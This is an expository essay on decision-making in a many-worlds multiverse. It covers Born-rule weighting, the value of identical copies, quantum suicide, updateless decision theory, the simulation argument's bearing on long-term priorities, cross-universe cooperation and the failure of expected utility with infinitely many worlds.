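Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, notes that critics offer rules like these to show that his conclusion doesn't follow, not as serious advice. He responds by identifying the axiom that each rule breaks. Price is willing to reject the axioms. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The unequal will is better for six children and worse for none, so a rule that compares the wills child by child must favour it. Price says many of us would think the unequal will worse because it is unjust. Another review of the dispute, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), lists Price among the critics who remain unconvinced.

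One reply to Price is that preferences about the whole multiverse are unstable. Suppose the walker values variety and lets a quantum measurement decide her career, so that half her successors by weight become doctors and half become musicians. If they would all rather be doctors, the musicians will retrain and the plan will fail. Wallace requires preferences to be consistent over time, which rules out plans like this.

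However, the plan fails only if the musicians no longer care about variety across the multiverse. If they care about it as much as the walker did, they have a reason to keep playing. The instability comes from this change in values, which a person who cares about the whole multiverse need not undergo.

The other reply is that these preferences are unworkable. Greaves thinks it is extremely difficult to construct a systematic alternative to the Born rule without counting branches. Price suggests a form of equality that doesn't count branches, in which every outcome that occurs has the same kind of claim on our attention and the claims aren't assigned numbers. This avoids the problem that branches have no definite number, but it gives the walker almost no guidance, because nearly every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch whatever she does.

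The square-root rule is harder to dismiss as unworkable. It uses the ordinary branch weights, and it ranks any two multiverses that differ in how much life survives. It is hard to apply in practice because the value of saving life in one branch depends on how much life survives in all the others, which nobody can observe.

### One more copy of something common

People who reject linear value usually appeal to diminishing returns. A second copy of a book is worth less to a library than the first, and a second copy of a life might also add less. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai imagines that our world is a simulation and that 100 identical copies of it are running on separate computers. The owners have nearly run out of money. They can either shut down 99 copies and keep one for certain, or take a bet with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance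 of losing them all.

The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, but Dai would rather keep one for certain, and he guesses most people would agree. He thinks extra identical copies add little value, which would also explain why people see little value in a universe filled with copies of one blissful mind. A commenter imagined nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, with room for only two people, and thought it would be strange to choose the survivors at random when we could keep one Bob and Alice. In an informal forum poll, *what value extra copies*, one person went further and gave no value to copies that never diverge, reasoning that they are one person with one set of thoughts.

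Another commenter asked what would change if somebody else were safely running 50 more copies. Losing all 100 would then no longer end anything, and the bet would seem about as good as keeping one copy for certain. A large enough multiverse always contains more copies somewhere, so he concluded that we should be indifferent after all. He also considered letting the owners switch everything off and spend the money on enjoying themselves. He thought this was worse than the other two options, but if there are always more copies elsewhere, someone who gives no value to extra copies can't easily explain why.

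Dai had noticed a version of this problem. If extra copies add little, we shouldn't much mind dying as long as copies of us live on in other branches, but we do mind. He had no theory of why the intuition that extra copies add little applies to copies in a computer but much less to quantum branches. Part of the answer may be that branches soon stop being identical. Two successors of the same person who took different jobs ten years ago have led different lives, so the second life doesn't repeat the first.

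Doubling a branch's weight doesn't add different lives or new kinds of experience to the multiverse, and in that respect it resembles running the same simulation twice. *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses the view that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter, and finds a tension between this view and many-worlds theory. If running an experience twice adds no value, it is hard to see why doubling its weight should. Someone who thinks the second run adds no value therefore needs a separate reason to use the Born rule in their decisions.

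### The last elephants on Earth

Most people think it is worse for a species to fall from 1,000 members to none than from 1,001,000 to 1,000,000. Critics of diminishing value ask how much we should pay to save the last thousand elephants on Earth in each of the following cases:

- There are no elephants anywhere else.
- A million elephants live on a planet so far away that nothing we do could ever affect them.
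- Space is infinite, and at enormous intervals matter falls together by chance into an elephant.
- Our universe is finite, but there are elephants in many other quantum branches.

If the value of elephants is the square root of their number, the last thousand on Earth are worth about 31.6 when there are no others. When there are a million more on the distant planet, the thousand on Earth are worth $\sqrt{1{,}001{,}000}-\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.5. We should therefore pay up to 63 times as much to save them in the first case as in the second, even though everything we could ever observe might be the same in both. In the infinite universe, the number of elephants is already infinite, so a thousand more make no difference. Using shares of measure instead of numbers avoids the infinity, but the value of the elephants on Earth still depends on how common elephants are in places we can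 never see.

One could reply that only the survival of elephants here matters, so we should pay the same in every case. But then the value of a herd seems to depend on where the person judging it lives. If she moved permanently to the distant planet, the elephants on Earth would become the remote ones, and it would be odd if her move made their extinction less bad. Weighting animals by how likely she is ever to interact with them would have the same result.

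It isn't absurd in itself for value to depend on distant facts. A manuscript is more precious if every other copy has burned, even if those copies were on another continent. But a librarian can find out about the other copies, whereas we may never learn whether there are elephants beyond the observable universe. If value is linear, we don't need to know, because a thousand elephants are worth the same however many others exist. We would then have to give up the idea that losing the last elephants is especially bad, except for its effects on people and other animals.

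### Why small choices come out almost the same

In most decisions, the walker doesn't have to settle this dispute. Suppose life, or anything else she values, already has a share $M$ of the multiverse, and one of her acts would raise it by a tiny amount $e$. If $F$ is smooth, its graph is almost a straight line over such a short distance, so the gain is

$$F(M+e)-F(M)\approx F'(M)\,e,$$

where $F'(M)$ is the slope of the graph at $M$. If the act instead has several possible results, with a probability $p_i$ of raising the share by $e_i$, the expected gain is about

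$$F'(M)\sum_i p_i e_i.$$

The slope is the same for all the acts she is considering. If it is positive, the best act is almost always the one with the largest expected change in measure, which is also the act she would choose if her values were linear.

Take $F(M)=\sqrt M$, with $M=0.25$ and $e=10^{-9}$. The slope is $1/(2\sqrt{0.25})=1$, so the gain should be about $10^{-9}$. The exact gain is smaller by about $10^{-18}$, or one part in a billion.

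If the walker must choose between a certain gain of $e$ and a 50 per cent chance of $2e$, the certain gain is worth about $10^{-9}-10^{-18}$ and the gamble about $10^{-9}-2\times10^{-18}$. She prefers the certain gain, but only very slightly. If the gamble's chance of success were even a millionth higher, she should take it. Her dislike of risk, which was strong when the machine threatened everything, has almost disappeared.

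A commenter on *quantum versus logical bombs* made this point without the algebra. If the machine exists in only a few of a huge number of branches, it makes little difference whether it is certain to kill 90 per cent of those few or has a 90 per cent chance of killing them all. Another commenter replied that the difference is large if the machine can reach every branch, because $e$ is then no longer small. The change can also be large if very many agents make the same choice for the same reasons.

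### Shared uncertainty and rare goods

Even a tiny act can be worth different amounts if the walker is unsure about a fact that holds in every world. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that civilisations usually survive, in which case life has a share of 0.81, or that they usually fail, in which case it has a share of 0.01. If value is the square root of life's share, the slope is about 0.56 in the first case and 5 in the second, so a small gain is worth nine times as much if civilisations usually fail.

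She therefore chooses like someone with linear values who is 90 per cent confident that civilisations usually fail. She should prefer a project that helps only if they usually fail, even if it helps somewhat less than a project that works only if they usually survive. As with Mr Smith's bets on his wife's operation, an observer might mistake a fact about her values for a belief. She needs no such adjustment if she is unsure about $M$ but the success of her acts is independent of it, because the average slope is then still a common factor that cancels out.

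The approximation assumes that $e$ is tiny compared with $M$, so it also fails for very rare goods. Suppose the walker could create a kind of music that exists nowhere else, so that $M=0$, and give it a share of $10^{-9}$. With the square root, this is worth about 0.00003, more than 30,000 times as much as the same increase for something that already had a share of 0.25. A 50 per cent chance of twice the share would be worth only 71 per cent as much as the certain gain, so she should be very cautious.

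How often this happens depends on how she describes what she values. Music in general is probably common wherever there is life, but her unfinished song may exist almost nowhere except in branches where she or someone very like her finishes it. If she values the song for its own sake, and not just as more music, her choices could affect a large part of its total measure despite affecting only a tiny part of the multiverse.

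### Adding up or averaging over survivors

The most serious practical question about measure is whether a person loses anything by dying in some branches if she lives on in others. In the thought experiment usually called *quantum suicide*, a person survives a quantum event in half of the branches by weight and dies at once in the rest. The fact that there is no experience of being dead doesn't show that she has nothing to fear for herself, though some people argue that it does because it means she should expect to survive.

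Suppose her life is worth 10 per unit of measure, and a prize would raise that to 12 in the branches where she survives. The argument that she has nothing to fear depends on averaging only over those branches.

| | Measure of survivors | Value per unit | Total | Average over survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the event | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Going through with it | 0.5 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The average rises because it ignores everyone who has died. The total falls because half of her future has gone.

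Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, argues that this loss is real and that the opposite view confuses measure with probability. As long as nobody dies, the total amount of consciousness stays the same and measure and probability change together, so they are easy to confuse. When a person dies in some branches, the total falls. The probability of being a survivor, among those who remain, is 1, but the survivors have no more measure than if nobody had died. For practical purposes, Mallah treats the event as equivalent to a 50 per cent chance of death.

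He supports this with an example that involves no quantum theory. In a very large universe, many planets contain someone exactly like you. If all of them take the same deadly risk, half die, and the survivors gain nothing from those deaths. If the victims lived for several more minutes, knowing what was happening, everybody would agree that something terrible had occurred. The survivors would be in the same condition whether the deaths were slow or instant, so making the deaths instant can't restore what the victims have lost.

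The philosopher Paul Tappenden disagreed, because he thought that the weights guiding a person's expectations could differ from branch weights when her life is at risk. Mallah answers that this would help only if the surviving branches gained consciousness when she died in another branch, but nothing in one branch can affect the others. He also points out that a person nearly always survives in some branch, so if her measure never fell, most of her experience would come at ages far beyond a normal human life. It would then be very surprising to find oneself at an ordinary age, as we all do.

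Mallah concedes that rationality alone doesn't dictate what anyone should value. When he talked with believers in the argument, he asked questions such as whether they would rather relive the same moments or die, and he concluded that they all wanted more measure and had misunderstood what they would lose. These conversations are weak evidence about other people's values. A stronger reason to reject averaging is that it can count the loss of a good life as an improvement just because another life is slightly better, which can't be a sensible way to care about one's future. Suppose a woman's life is worth 10 in half of the branches and 9 in the other half. If she dies in the second half, the average over the branches where she survives rises from 9.5 to 10.

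The argument also fails if value grows more slowly than measure. If value is the square root of measure, halving the measure of something still destroys about 29 per cent of its value. Only someone who thought that a tiny remaining share was as good as the whole would regard the deaths as no loss, and she would have to think the same when her friends and children died. In the branches where she dies, the people who love her lose her as completely as they would in a single world.

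### Splitting the risk across branches

Some people who want humanity to survive in at least part of the multiverse have proposed using quantum randomness for major decisions. Suppose governments must choose between two policies, one that will prevent a catastrophe and one that will cause it, and nobody has any idea which is which. If they decide in the ordinary way and choose the same policy in nearly every branch, there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity survives in almost all branches and a 50 per cent chance that it survives in almost none. If they let a quantum measurement decide, humanity will certainly survive in half of the branches.

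The expected measure of survivors is one half in both cases, so the measurement doesn't make anyone safer, and someone with linear values has no reason to use it. For someone who uses the square root, the measurement raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.71. She would prefer it even if careful thought gave governments a 60 per cent chance of picking the right policy, and would change her mind only if that chance rose above 71 per cent. People with linear values would find this appalling, because it sacrifices a tenth of all the branches to make sure that some survive.

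Randomising also makes it certain that the catastrophe happens in half of the branches. Someone who thinks it matters greatly that humanity survives in at least one branch might also think it matters greatly that such a catastrophe happens in none, which would give her a reason to prefer the ordinary decision.

In practice, the branches probably differ enough already. Quantum effects influence the movements of individual molecules, and those movements affect which genes a child inherits. Over a century or so, different branches will contain different people, who will make different decisions. Adding one more quantum choice is therefore very unlikely to determine whether there are any survivors, though it could change how many there are.

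The benefit shrinks further when we count the rest of the multiverse. If life already has a share of 0.25 elsewhere and the two policies affect only a billionth of the multiverse, then under the square-root function, splitting the risk is worth less than a billionth of what is at stake. Splitting would justify a significant sacrifice only for someone whose concern diminishes steeply with measure and who believes that what she wants to save barely exists outside the part of the multiverse her decision affects.

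## Which of its many copies should an agent decide for?

A decision can affect far more of the multiverse than the person making it can reach. The walker has counterparts elsewhere in the multiverse who reason as she does, so if she decides to take the umbrella, they do too. They all have the same evidence, but some of their choices matter much more than others. One walker may be carrying the only notes for a new vaccine, and another may live in a world that will end before the rain starts.

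### Where she is and where her choice matters

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) quotes a remark credited to Michael Vassar about a man who thinks he is Napoleon. According to the remark, the man should act like Napoleon even though everyone who thinks this way is in a mental hospital, because his actions matter a great deal if he is right.

Suppose a thousand patients and one real general all have this belief, and none of them can tell which he is. Each can spend the morning planning a battle or sitting in the garden. A morning in the garden is worth 1 to anyone. A plan is worth 10,000 if the planner has an army and nothing if he doesn't. If they all plan, the total is 10,000, compared with 1,001 if they all sit in the garden. So planning is the better choice, even though each man is almost certainly a patient. With 20,000 patients, the garden would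 be better.

Where a man is most likely to be and where his choice matters most are therefore separate questions, and he needs to answer both. An ordinary expected utility calculation combines the answers. For one man who doesn't know who he is, planning is worth 10,000/1,001, or about 10, and the garden is worth 1.

David Matolcsi uses himself as an example. Few people ever think about whether they live in a computer simulation. An advanced civilisation might want to study those who do, and it could run many short simulations of just the hours they spend thinking about it. So while Matolcsi is writing about the subject, his best guess is that he is in one of these simulations and that it will end when he finishes. He thinks there is a decent chance that a message of thanks will appear in the sky first. But he would refuse to bet 100 dollars that it will appear, because if he won he would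 have no time to spend the money. He makes nearly all his decisions as if he were outside any simulation, because his decisions have the largest effects there.

He also tells a story about an adviser that answers only the question about likelihood. A government asks an honest, superintelligent oracle whether its president will later approve of going to war with neighbouring aliens or of giving them territory. Simulators who favour the aliens have run many copies of the situation that take little computing power and in which giving in turns out well. The oracle concludes that it is probably in one of these copies and reports that it expects the president to approve of giving in. But the government that asked is not in a simulation, and it loses its planets. The oracle's probabilities were reasonable if each copy of the oracle counts equally. But the decision would affect whole planets outside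 the simulations and only a few small programs inside them, so for the government's purposes the oracle needed to weight each copy by what the decision would change.

### Choosing a rule for everyone in the same position

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, offers a way to choose without first asking which copy one is. The agent compares complete plans, or policies, like the walker's plan to carry the umbrella only under a grey sky. If world $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $U_i(\pi)$ is the value of what happens there when every decider correlated with her follows the policy $\pi$, she picks the policy that maximises

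$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(\pi).$$

Dai's first version compared single acts, but he soon revised it to compare whole policies. In the hospital example, the policy "plan if you think you are Napoleon" totals 10,000, and "sit in the garden if you think you are Napoleon" totals 1,001. Someone who thinks he is Napoleon can compare these totals without estimating his chance of being the general.

Choosing a policy can also lead to a different decision than calculating one person's effects. For example, two exact copies of the walker are in sealed rooms, and each can keep 100 dollars or give it up so that the other receives 300. Whatever the other copy does, a walker is 100 dollars better off keeping the money, so someone who considers only what she causes will keep it. Both copies then end up with 100 dollars. On Dai's theory, the real options are the rules "keep" and "give", and "give" leaves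 each copy with 300 dollars.

The word "updateless" refers to a more controversial feature. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a quantum coin with equally weighted outcomes. On tails, the predictor asks the walker for 100 dollars. On heads, it gives her 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Once she sees tails, paying can only make her poorer, because nothing she does will bring her the 10,000 dollars. But a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 dollars, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so under Dai's theory she should pay.

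In a single world, this looks like paying for a prize in a lottery she has already lost. Paying makes more sense if many-worlds theory is true, because a counterpart in the heads branch really does have the money. But the walker has a reason to pay only if, after seeing tails, she still cares about the heads branch as much as she did before the toss. Someone who then cares only about her own branch could refuse without being mistaken about the facts, though before the toss she would have wanted to commit herself to paying.

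Choosing by policy enlarges the share of the multiverse that a choice affects. If one walker's branch has a share of $10^{-30}$ and a trillion walkers with equal shares decide alike, the decision affects a share of $10^{-18}$. This doesn't change whether to take the umbrella if it helps all the walkers equally, because the benefit and the nuisance both grow by a factor of a trillion.

Which copies an agent decides for can matter when value is not proportional to measure, because the argument for treating value as linear applies only to small changes. Suppose life has a share of 0.25 and its value is the square root of that share. Suppose also that so many agents are correlated that their common choice could either add 0.1 for certain or gamble on adding 0.2 everywhere at once. The certain gain is worth about 0.092 and a successful gamble about 0.171, so they should gamble only if the chance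 of success is above about 54 per cent. A single agent with a tiny effect should gamble at any chance noticeably above 50 per cent.

### How far does the correlation extend?

An exact copy with the same evidence makes the same choice, apart from random accidents in the brain. There is no agreed way to measure how strongly an agent's choice correlates with the choices of agents who aren't exact copies. Matolcsi suggests that when he takes an umbrella, a businessman in Kuala Lumpur may be using almost the same reasoning to decide on sunscreen, and some alien may be using it for a purpose we wouldn't recognise. If so, the relevant rule is something like "take easy precautions against bad weather", and very many agents follow it. But agents who follow such a broad rule can still differ in ways that affect their choices. The businessman may burn easily, or have left his sunscreen at home, in which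 case Matolcsi's choice indicates very little about his.

How many people a voter is deciding for can depend heavily on how her decision is described. Matolcsi disagrees with the argument that she should vote because her choice is correlated with many others, even though one vote is unlikely to decide an election. Suppose a million people support her candidate, and a hundred of them decide whether to vote by thinking about correlated decisions. If that argument persuades her to vote, only those hundred share her reasoning. The rest vote out of habit or duty, or because their own vote might change the result, and they would do so whether or not the argument persuaded her. Matolcsi thinks the chance that her own vote changes the result is already a good reason to vote.

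A commenter doubted that anyone understands correlation well enough to call other people's estimates too high. The commenter had once asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop a related theory, how correlation should work. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested imagining that you know a great deal about how similar other voters are to you but have never seen a poll or heard how anyone votes. The correlation should roughly resemble the change in your expectations about them when you learn your own choice. This is only a comparison, and it did not satisfy the commenter, but it suggests why the walker's vote is a poor guide to how habitual voters behave, since she knows that their reasons differ from hers.

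Correlation could also work against her. Matolcsi imagines an "Anti-Me" with the same measure as himself, the same way of deciding and exactly opposite values. Whenever Matolcsi picks up a five-dollar bill to use for something good, the Anti-Me picks one up to use against it, so Matolcsi gains nothing. If everyone had such an opponent, nobody would have a reason to do anything. Matolcsi doesn't believe everyone has one, and he assumes it is generally good when agents across the multiverse pursue their goals.

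This assumption leads him to modest advice. Since we know little about who else exists and how their choices depend on ours, each agent should look around her own world and try to keep good options open for herself and agents like her. She should also be somewhat more honest and merciful than her local aims require, because those habits would probably help if agents elsewhere shared them. This is mostly what she would have done without knowing about correlated copies.

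### Simulated copies

The advice is harder to follow if most of the agents who share her evidence are in simulations. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations fail to reach the stage at which they could simulate people like us, almost none that reach it choose to run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. Tomasik expects most simulations of our period to be short, because the computing power needed for one long simulation could run many short ones.

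Let there be $N$ short-lived simulated copies of the walker for each unsimulated one. She can work on a long-term project that is worth $F$ outside the simulations and nothing inside them, because they end too soon. Or she can do something useful in the short term, which is worth $s$ wherever she is. All $N+1$ copies choose alike, so the long-term project is better when

$$F>(N+1)s.$$

She gets the same condition if she thinks of herself as just one of them. Her chance of being unsimulated is $1/(N+1)$, so the project has an expected value of $F/(N+1)$, which she compares with $s$.

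The table shows the totals when $F$ is a million and $s$ is 1.

| Simulated copies | Chance of being simulated | Long-term total | Short-term total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,999,999 | 99.99999% | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

In the second row, she is almost certainly in a simulation but should still choose the long-term project. In the third, there are so many copies that helping in the short term is ten times better.

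Tomasik used this kind of reasoning against what he calls "far-future fanaticism", the view that short-term help is negligible except for its effects on the far future, because so many people may live over billions of years. Defenders of this view can grant that they are probably simulated but argue that, if they are not, their long-term influence is astronomically large, whereas short-term help can never have astronomical effects. Tomasik replies that short-term help can have such effects if there are astronomically many copies of the helper, since each copy gives the same help.

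His fuller calculation makes $F$, $N$ and $s$ depend on one another. Let $E$ be the amount of conscious life on Earth over the next century or two, and let $C$ be the average amount in a civilisation's long-term future. A unit of future life might be $k$ times as important to influence, because digital minds could have very intense experiences and be easier to shape. But the future is hard to steer, which multiplies the value of trying by a small factor $d$. The long-term project is then proportional to $kdC$, and short-term help is proportional to $E$. If civilisations devote a share $q$ of all their future conscious life to simulations of planets at about our stage, there are roughly $qC/E$ simulated Earths for each real one. On these simplifying assumptions,

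$$\frac{F}{(N+1)s}=\frac{kdC}{qC+E}\approx\frac{kd}{q}.$$

The approximation holds when the future is vast and $q$ is not extremely small. The size of the future cancels out because a civilisation with more computing power has more at stake in the long run but also runs more copies of us.

Tomasik used $k=10^4$, $d=10^{-3}$ and $q=10^{-6}$, which still makes the long-term project about ten million times better than short-term help. His $d$ includes a factor of ten because we don't know which acts will help and a factor of a hundred because later generations may undo them. If $C$ is $10^{30}$ times $E$, counting the simulations cuts the long-term project's advantage from $10^{31}$ to $10^7$. With $k=1$ and $q=0.1$ instead, short-term help is a hundred times better. Tomasik thinks $q$ could be close to 1 or below $10^{-15}$, and he concludes only that nobody should be confident that long-term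 aims overwhelm everything else.

The conclusion doesn't require certainty that simulations exist. If the walker assigns a 1 per cent chance to a billion simulated copies and a 99 per cent chance to none, short-term help has an expected total of about ten million times $s$. But the simulated copies must be able to help someone. If a simulation contains only one detailed mind, or ends after an evening, a good deed there may benefit nobody.

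Short-term help may do little good even in a well-populated simulation. Tomasik, who wants to reduce suffering, gives the example of replacing lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer. If the simulators model every insect's brain, a simulated Earth with fewer insects needs less computing power. Removing a tenth of the animals could then let the simulators run about a tenth more Earths, leaving nearly as much suffering as before. He thinks this is a serious worry, though weather and other unconscious processes would use some of the computing power, and simulators who wanted only a certain number of Earths would not run more just because each one needed less.

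Matolcsi reaches the long-term conclusion more directly. An unsimulated person at a crucial time in history may affect the future of a whole civilisation, which is vastly more than one simulated person can do. He calls this the reverse of Pascal's wager, because the gods almost certainly exist, in the form of simulators, but we should act as if they didn't, since more would then be at stake. This argument compares the unsimulated person with one simulated copy, but it should compare that person with all the copies together. Matolcsi could use Tomasik's estimates to make that comparison, but his conclusion would then depend on a guess about what distant civilisations do with their computers.

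He has another argument that avoids this guess. Powerful simulators might trade with a simulated civilisation, giving it resources if it would do the same for them in worlds where it runs the simulations. A civilisation that destroys itself, or never leaves its planet, has little to offer. So simulated people should also protect their civilisation's long-term prospects. If the long-term project is worth $f$ to each simulated copy for this reason, the project is better when $F+Nf>(N+1)s$. This is true for any number of copies if $f \geq s$ and $F > s$.

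That would settle the matter if we had good reason to believe in the trade. Tomasik considers a different way simulated people could have lasting effects, by showing their simulators something new. He finds it weak because one simulation out of many would add little, and the simulators might have values we would not want to serve. Trade avoids the worry about values, since each side gives in order to receive. But it requires simulators to predict what we would do with power we don't have, and to care enough about that to give us something in return.

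### Odds as shares of influence

Matolcsi also uses influence to decide how to bet between theories. He imagines two equally plausible theories about a million worlds. If theory A is true, all the worlds can support life, and if theory B is true, only one can. The worlds differ in a physical constant that ranges from 1 to 1,000,000, and scientists measure 343,551 in their own. Under the self-indication assumption, which counts observers, B has a probability of about one in a million.

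Matolcsi defines the odds on B as the share of his influence that lies in worlds where B is true. He divides his concern among six groups of worlds, and he and the people correlated with him can affect some groups much more than others. The weights below are relative to the first group.

| Group of worlds | Weight | Influence if A is true | Influence if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds of A and B | 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
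| All worlds of A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All worlds of B | 0.1 | 0 | almost 0 |
| Inhabited worlds of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| Inhabited worlds of A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Inhabited worlds of B | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

People in A's worlds can affect half of the first group, since half of the two million worlds belong to A. People in B can affect only one world in a million, which hardly changes B's average across all its worlds, but that world is the only one in the last group. Total influence is 1.15 if A is true and 0.05 if B is true, so B's share is 0.05/1.20, or about 4.2 per cent.

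Matolcsi then takes into account that probably nobody can affect more than a negligible part of space, most of which will stay empty whatever anyone does. The first three groups drop out because they count the empty parts too. That leaves 0.55 for A and 0.05 for B, the eleven-to-one ratio described earlier, so B's share is about 8.3 per cent.

Suppose a later experiment favours B by a factor of a thousand. Someone who followed self-indication would still give B a probability of only about 0.1 per cent, whereas Matolcsi would bet as if it were almost 99 per cent. His answer is closer to how scientists treat evidence, since few would keep such a strong preference for A after a clear result against it.

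The difference between the methods is even clearer if B had predicted from the start that the inhabited world would have the constant 343,551. Self-indication still gives B a probability of one half after the measurement, because each theory has exactly one inhabited world with that constant. This is a strange result, since B has just made a correct one-in-a-million prediction. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, Matolcsi argues that people who measured 122,101 are no longer in his position, because their result doesn't match B's prediction. His decision is then correlated with only one of A's million inhabited worlds, so his influence if A is true falls a millionfold. With the weights for inhabited worlds, the odds become about 90,000 to one in favour of B.

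Both results depend on Matolcsi reserving a small share of his care for B's inhabitants. He says he would reserve nothing if the difference between the theories were as ordinary as the result of a coin toss. If a coin toss had settled how many worlds could support life, he would accept the million-to-one odds. So he needs to distinguish deep differences between theories from ordinary ones. Someone who didn't know whether a law or a random event had fixed the number of habitable worlds wouldn't know which odds to use.

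Matolcsi applies the method to a worry about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Around 2008 a few people feared that switching it on would destroy the world. When faults delayed the start, some of them wondered whether the machine had destroyed everyone in the branches where it worked, so that people survived only in the branches where it had faults.

In his version, the machine develops a fault in one of a hundred equally weighted branches. If the machine is safe, people survive in all hundred. If it is deadly, they survive only in the branch with the fault, so every survivor sees one. People who see a fault should keep the odds they started with, even though it can seem to favour the deadly theory by a hundred to one. A rule such as "dismantle the machine after a fault" takes effect in 1 per cent of the branches on either theory, so they have the same influence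 on both. Considering only worlds that still contain people doesn't justify the hundred-to-one shift, because if the machine is deadly, most of those worlds are ones where people understood the danger and never built it.

He allows an exception for a very long run of faults. He gives a tiny weight to the special group of worlds where the machine is deadly, people built it anyway and someone is still alive. If that weight is a hundred-millionth and each fault has a 1 per cent chance, five faults in a row reduce his influence on everything else to a ten-billionth. Most of his remaining influence would then be over the special group, so he would want the machine destroyed. In practice, he would look for an ordinary explanation first.

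### Cooperation across universes

The correlated agents discussed so far mostly want the same things. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld argued that correlation also gives us a reason to help agents in other universes whose values differ from ours. He based this on the idea that people who reason alike should expect to choose alike, which he called "superrationality", Douglas Hofstadter's word. The proposal is now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

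Suppose the walker cares about elephants wherever they live, and an agent on an unreachable planet cares about music wherever anyone plays it. The walker's planet suits elephants poorly, so her resources can support either 2 herds or 10 orchestras. The other agent can support either 10 herds or 2 orchestras. If the walker supports herds, the two planets have 12 herds in total when the other agent also supports herds, and 2 when the other agent supports orchestras. If she supports orchestras, the totals are 10 and 0.

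| | The other agent supports music | The other agent supports elephants |
|---|---|---|
| She supports elephants | 2 | 12 |
| She supports music | 0 | 10 |

She gets 2 more herds by supporting elephants, whatever the other agent does. The other agent could reason the same way about music, and there would then be 2 herds and 2 orchestras. If each supports the other's cause, there are 10 of both. The two can't communicate, make a contract or punish cheating. But if they reason about this problem alike, her decision to support music is evidence that the other agent is supporting elephants.

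The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. Let $r$ be the amount by which her helping raises the probability that the other agent helps. She gives up 2 herds and can expect to gain $10r$, so helping is worthwhile when $r$ is above 0.2. For a universe with very many such agents, Oesterheld advises acting on a compromise between the values of those who would cooperate, and giving more help where it requires less sacrifice.

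The argument works only if reality is large enough to contain these agents. They also have to care about what happens outside their own universes. Someone who values elephants everywhere meets this condition, but someone who values only her own survival doesn't. The walker also needs some idea of what the agents want. She can't ask them, but she might guess that evolution often produces creatures who care about their young, dislike pain and value fair treatment, because those traits are useful in many environments.

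People who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem will reject the argument from the start, because the walker has no influence on the other agent's choice and gets two more herds by supporting elephants whatever that choice is. People who take only the closed box don't have this objection. Updateless decision theory can also support cooperation if it treats the two agents as following one rule. Whether it should treat them that way depends, again, on how far correlation extends.

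That question is harder here than it was for exact copies. The agents have different values, and probably different brains and histories, and each has an incentive to find a reason why it can keep its own resources while the other cooperates. If most agents never consider the argument, the walker learns nothing about them from her own choice. Knowing more about another agent can also weaken the evidence, because if she could already work out what it would do, learning her own choice would not change her expectations.

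Disagreement about weights could also remove the gains. Suppose the weights express how much each agent cares about a world, and the walker gives the other planet an eighth of the weight of her own, as the simplicity prior would if the other planet took three more bits to describe. Ten herds there are then worth 1.25 herds on her own planet, so she shouldn't give up 2 herds for them even if the correlation is perfect. If she cared more about the other planet than about her own, the exchange would be even better for her.

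Matolcsi accepts the general idea but expects it to have little effect on what anyone should do now. He thinks it gives us a reason to be somewhat kinder to beings with different values, and a wiser civilisation with far more resources could work out more precise trades. He doesn't expect this kindness to make one's enemies on Earth any nicer, since hardly any of them have heard of the argument. If anyone returns the favour, it will probably be an alien considering the same argument, who will be kind to another alien that shares one's values.

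## Does expected utility work with infinitely many worlds?

To choose a policy, the walker multiplies the value of what happens in each world by that world's weight and adds up the results. This sum always exists when there are finitely many worlds, but it may not when there are infinitely many, even if the weights add up to 1.

### When the sum has no answer

Suppose the worlds are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and world $n$ has a weight of $2^{-n}$, so the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Suppose also that world $n$ contains $2^n$ units of value. Each world contributes $2^{-n}\times2^n=1$ to the sum, so the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. If the walker could double the value of every world, each would contribute 2, but the total would still be infinite. The formula therefore gives her no reason to do it.

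The sum can also fail when an act helps some worlds and harms others. Suppose that taking the umbrella raises the value of each odd-numbered world by $2^n/n$ and lowers the value of each even-numbered world by $2^n/n$. The weighted effects are

$$1-\tfrac12+\tfrac13-\tfrac14+\dots,$$

which approaches 0.69, so she should take the umbrella. But she could instead add one gain, then eight losses, then the next gain and the next eight losses. This list also includes every world exactly once, and its sum approaches −0.35, so she should leave the umbrella at home. Worlds don't come in any particular order. She could start with the heaviest and work down, but under the simplicity prior, which worlds are heaviest depends on the choice of computer.

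The simplicity prior makes such failures likely, because a world can be enormous and still have a short description. In *Pascal’s Muggle*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates this with arrow notation for very large numbers. One arrow stands for an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows stand for repeated powers, so 3↑↑3 is $3^{27}$, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. A short program can calculate this number and then simulate that many people. Adding a fourth arrow takes only a few more bits, so the world's prior weight falls by a modest factor while its population grows by a vastly larger one.

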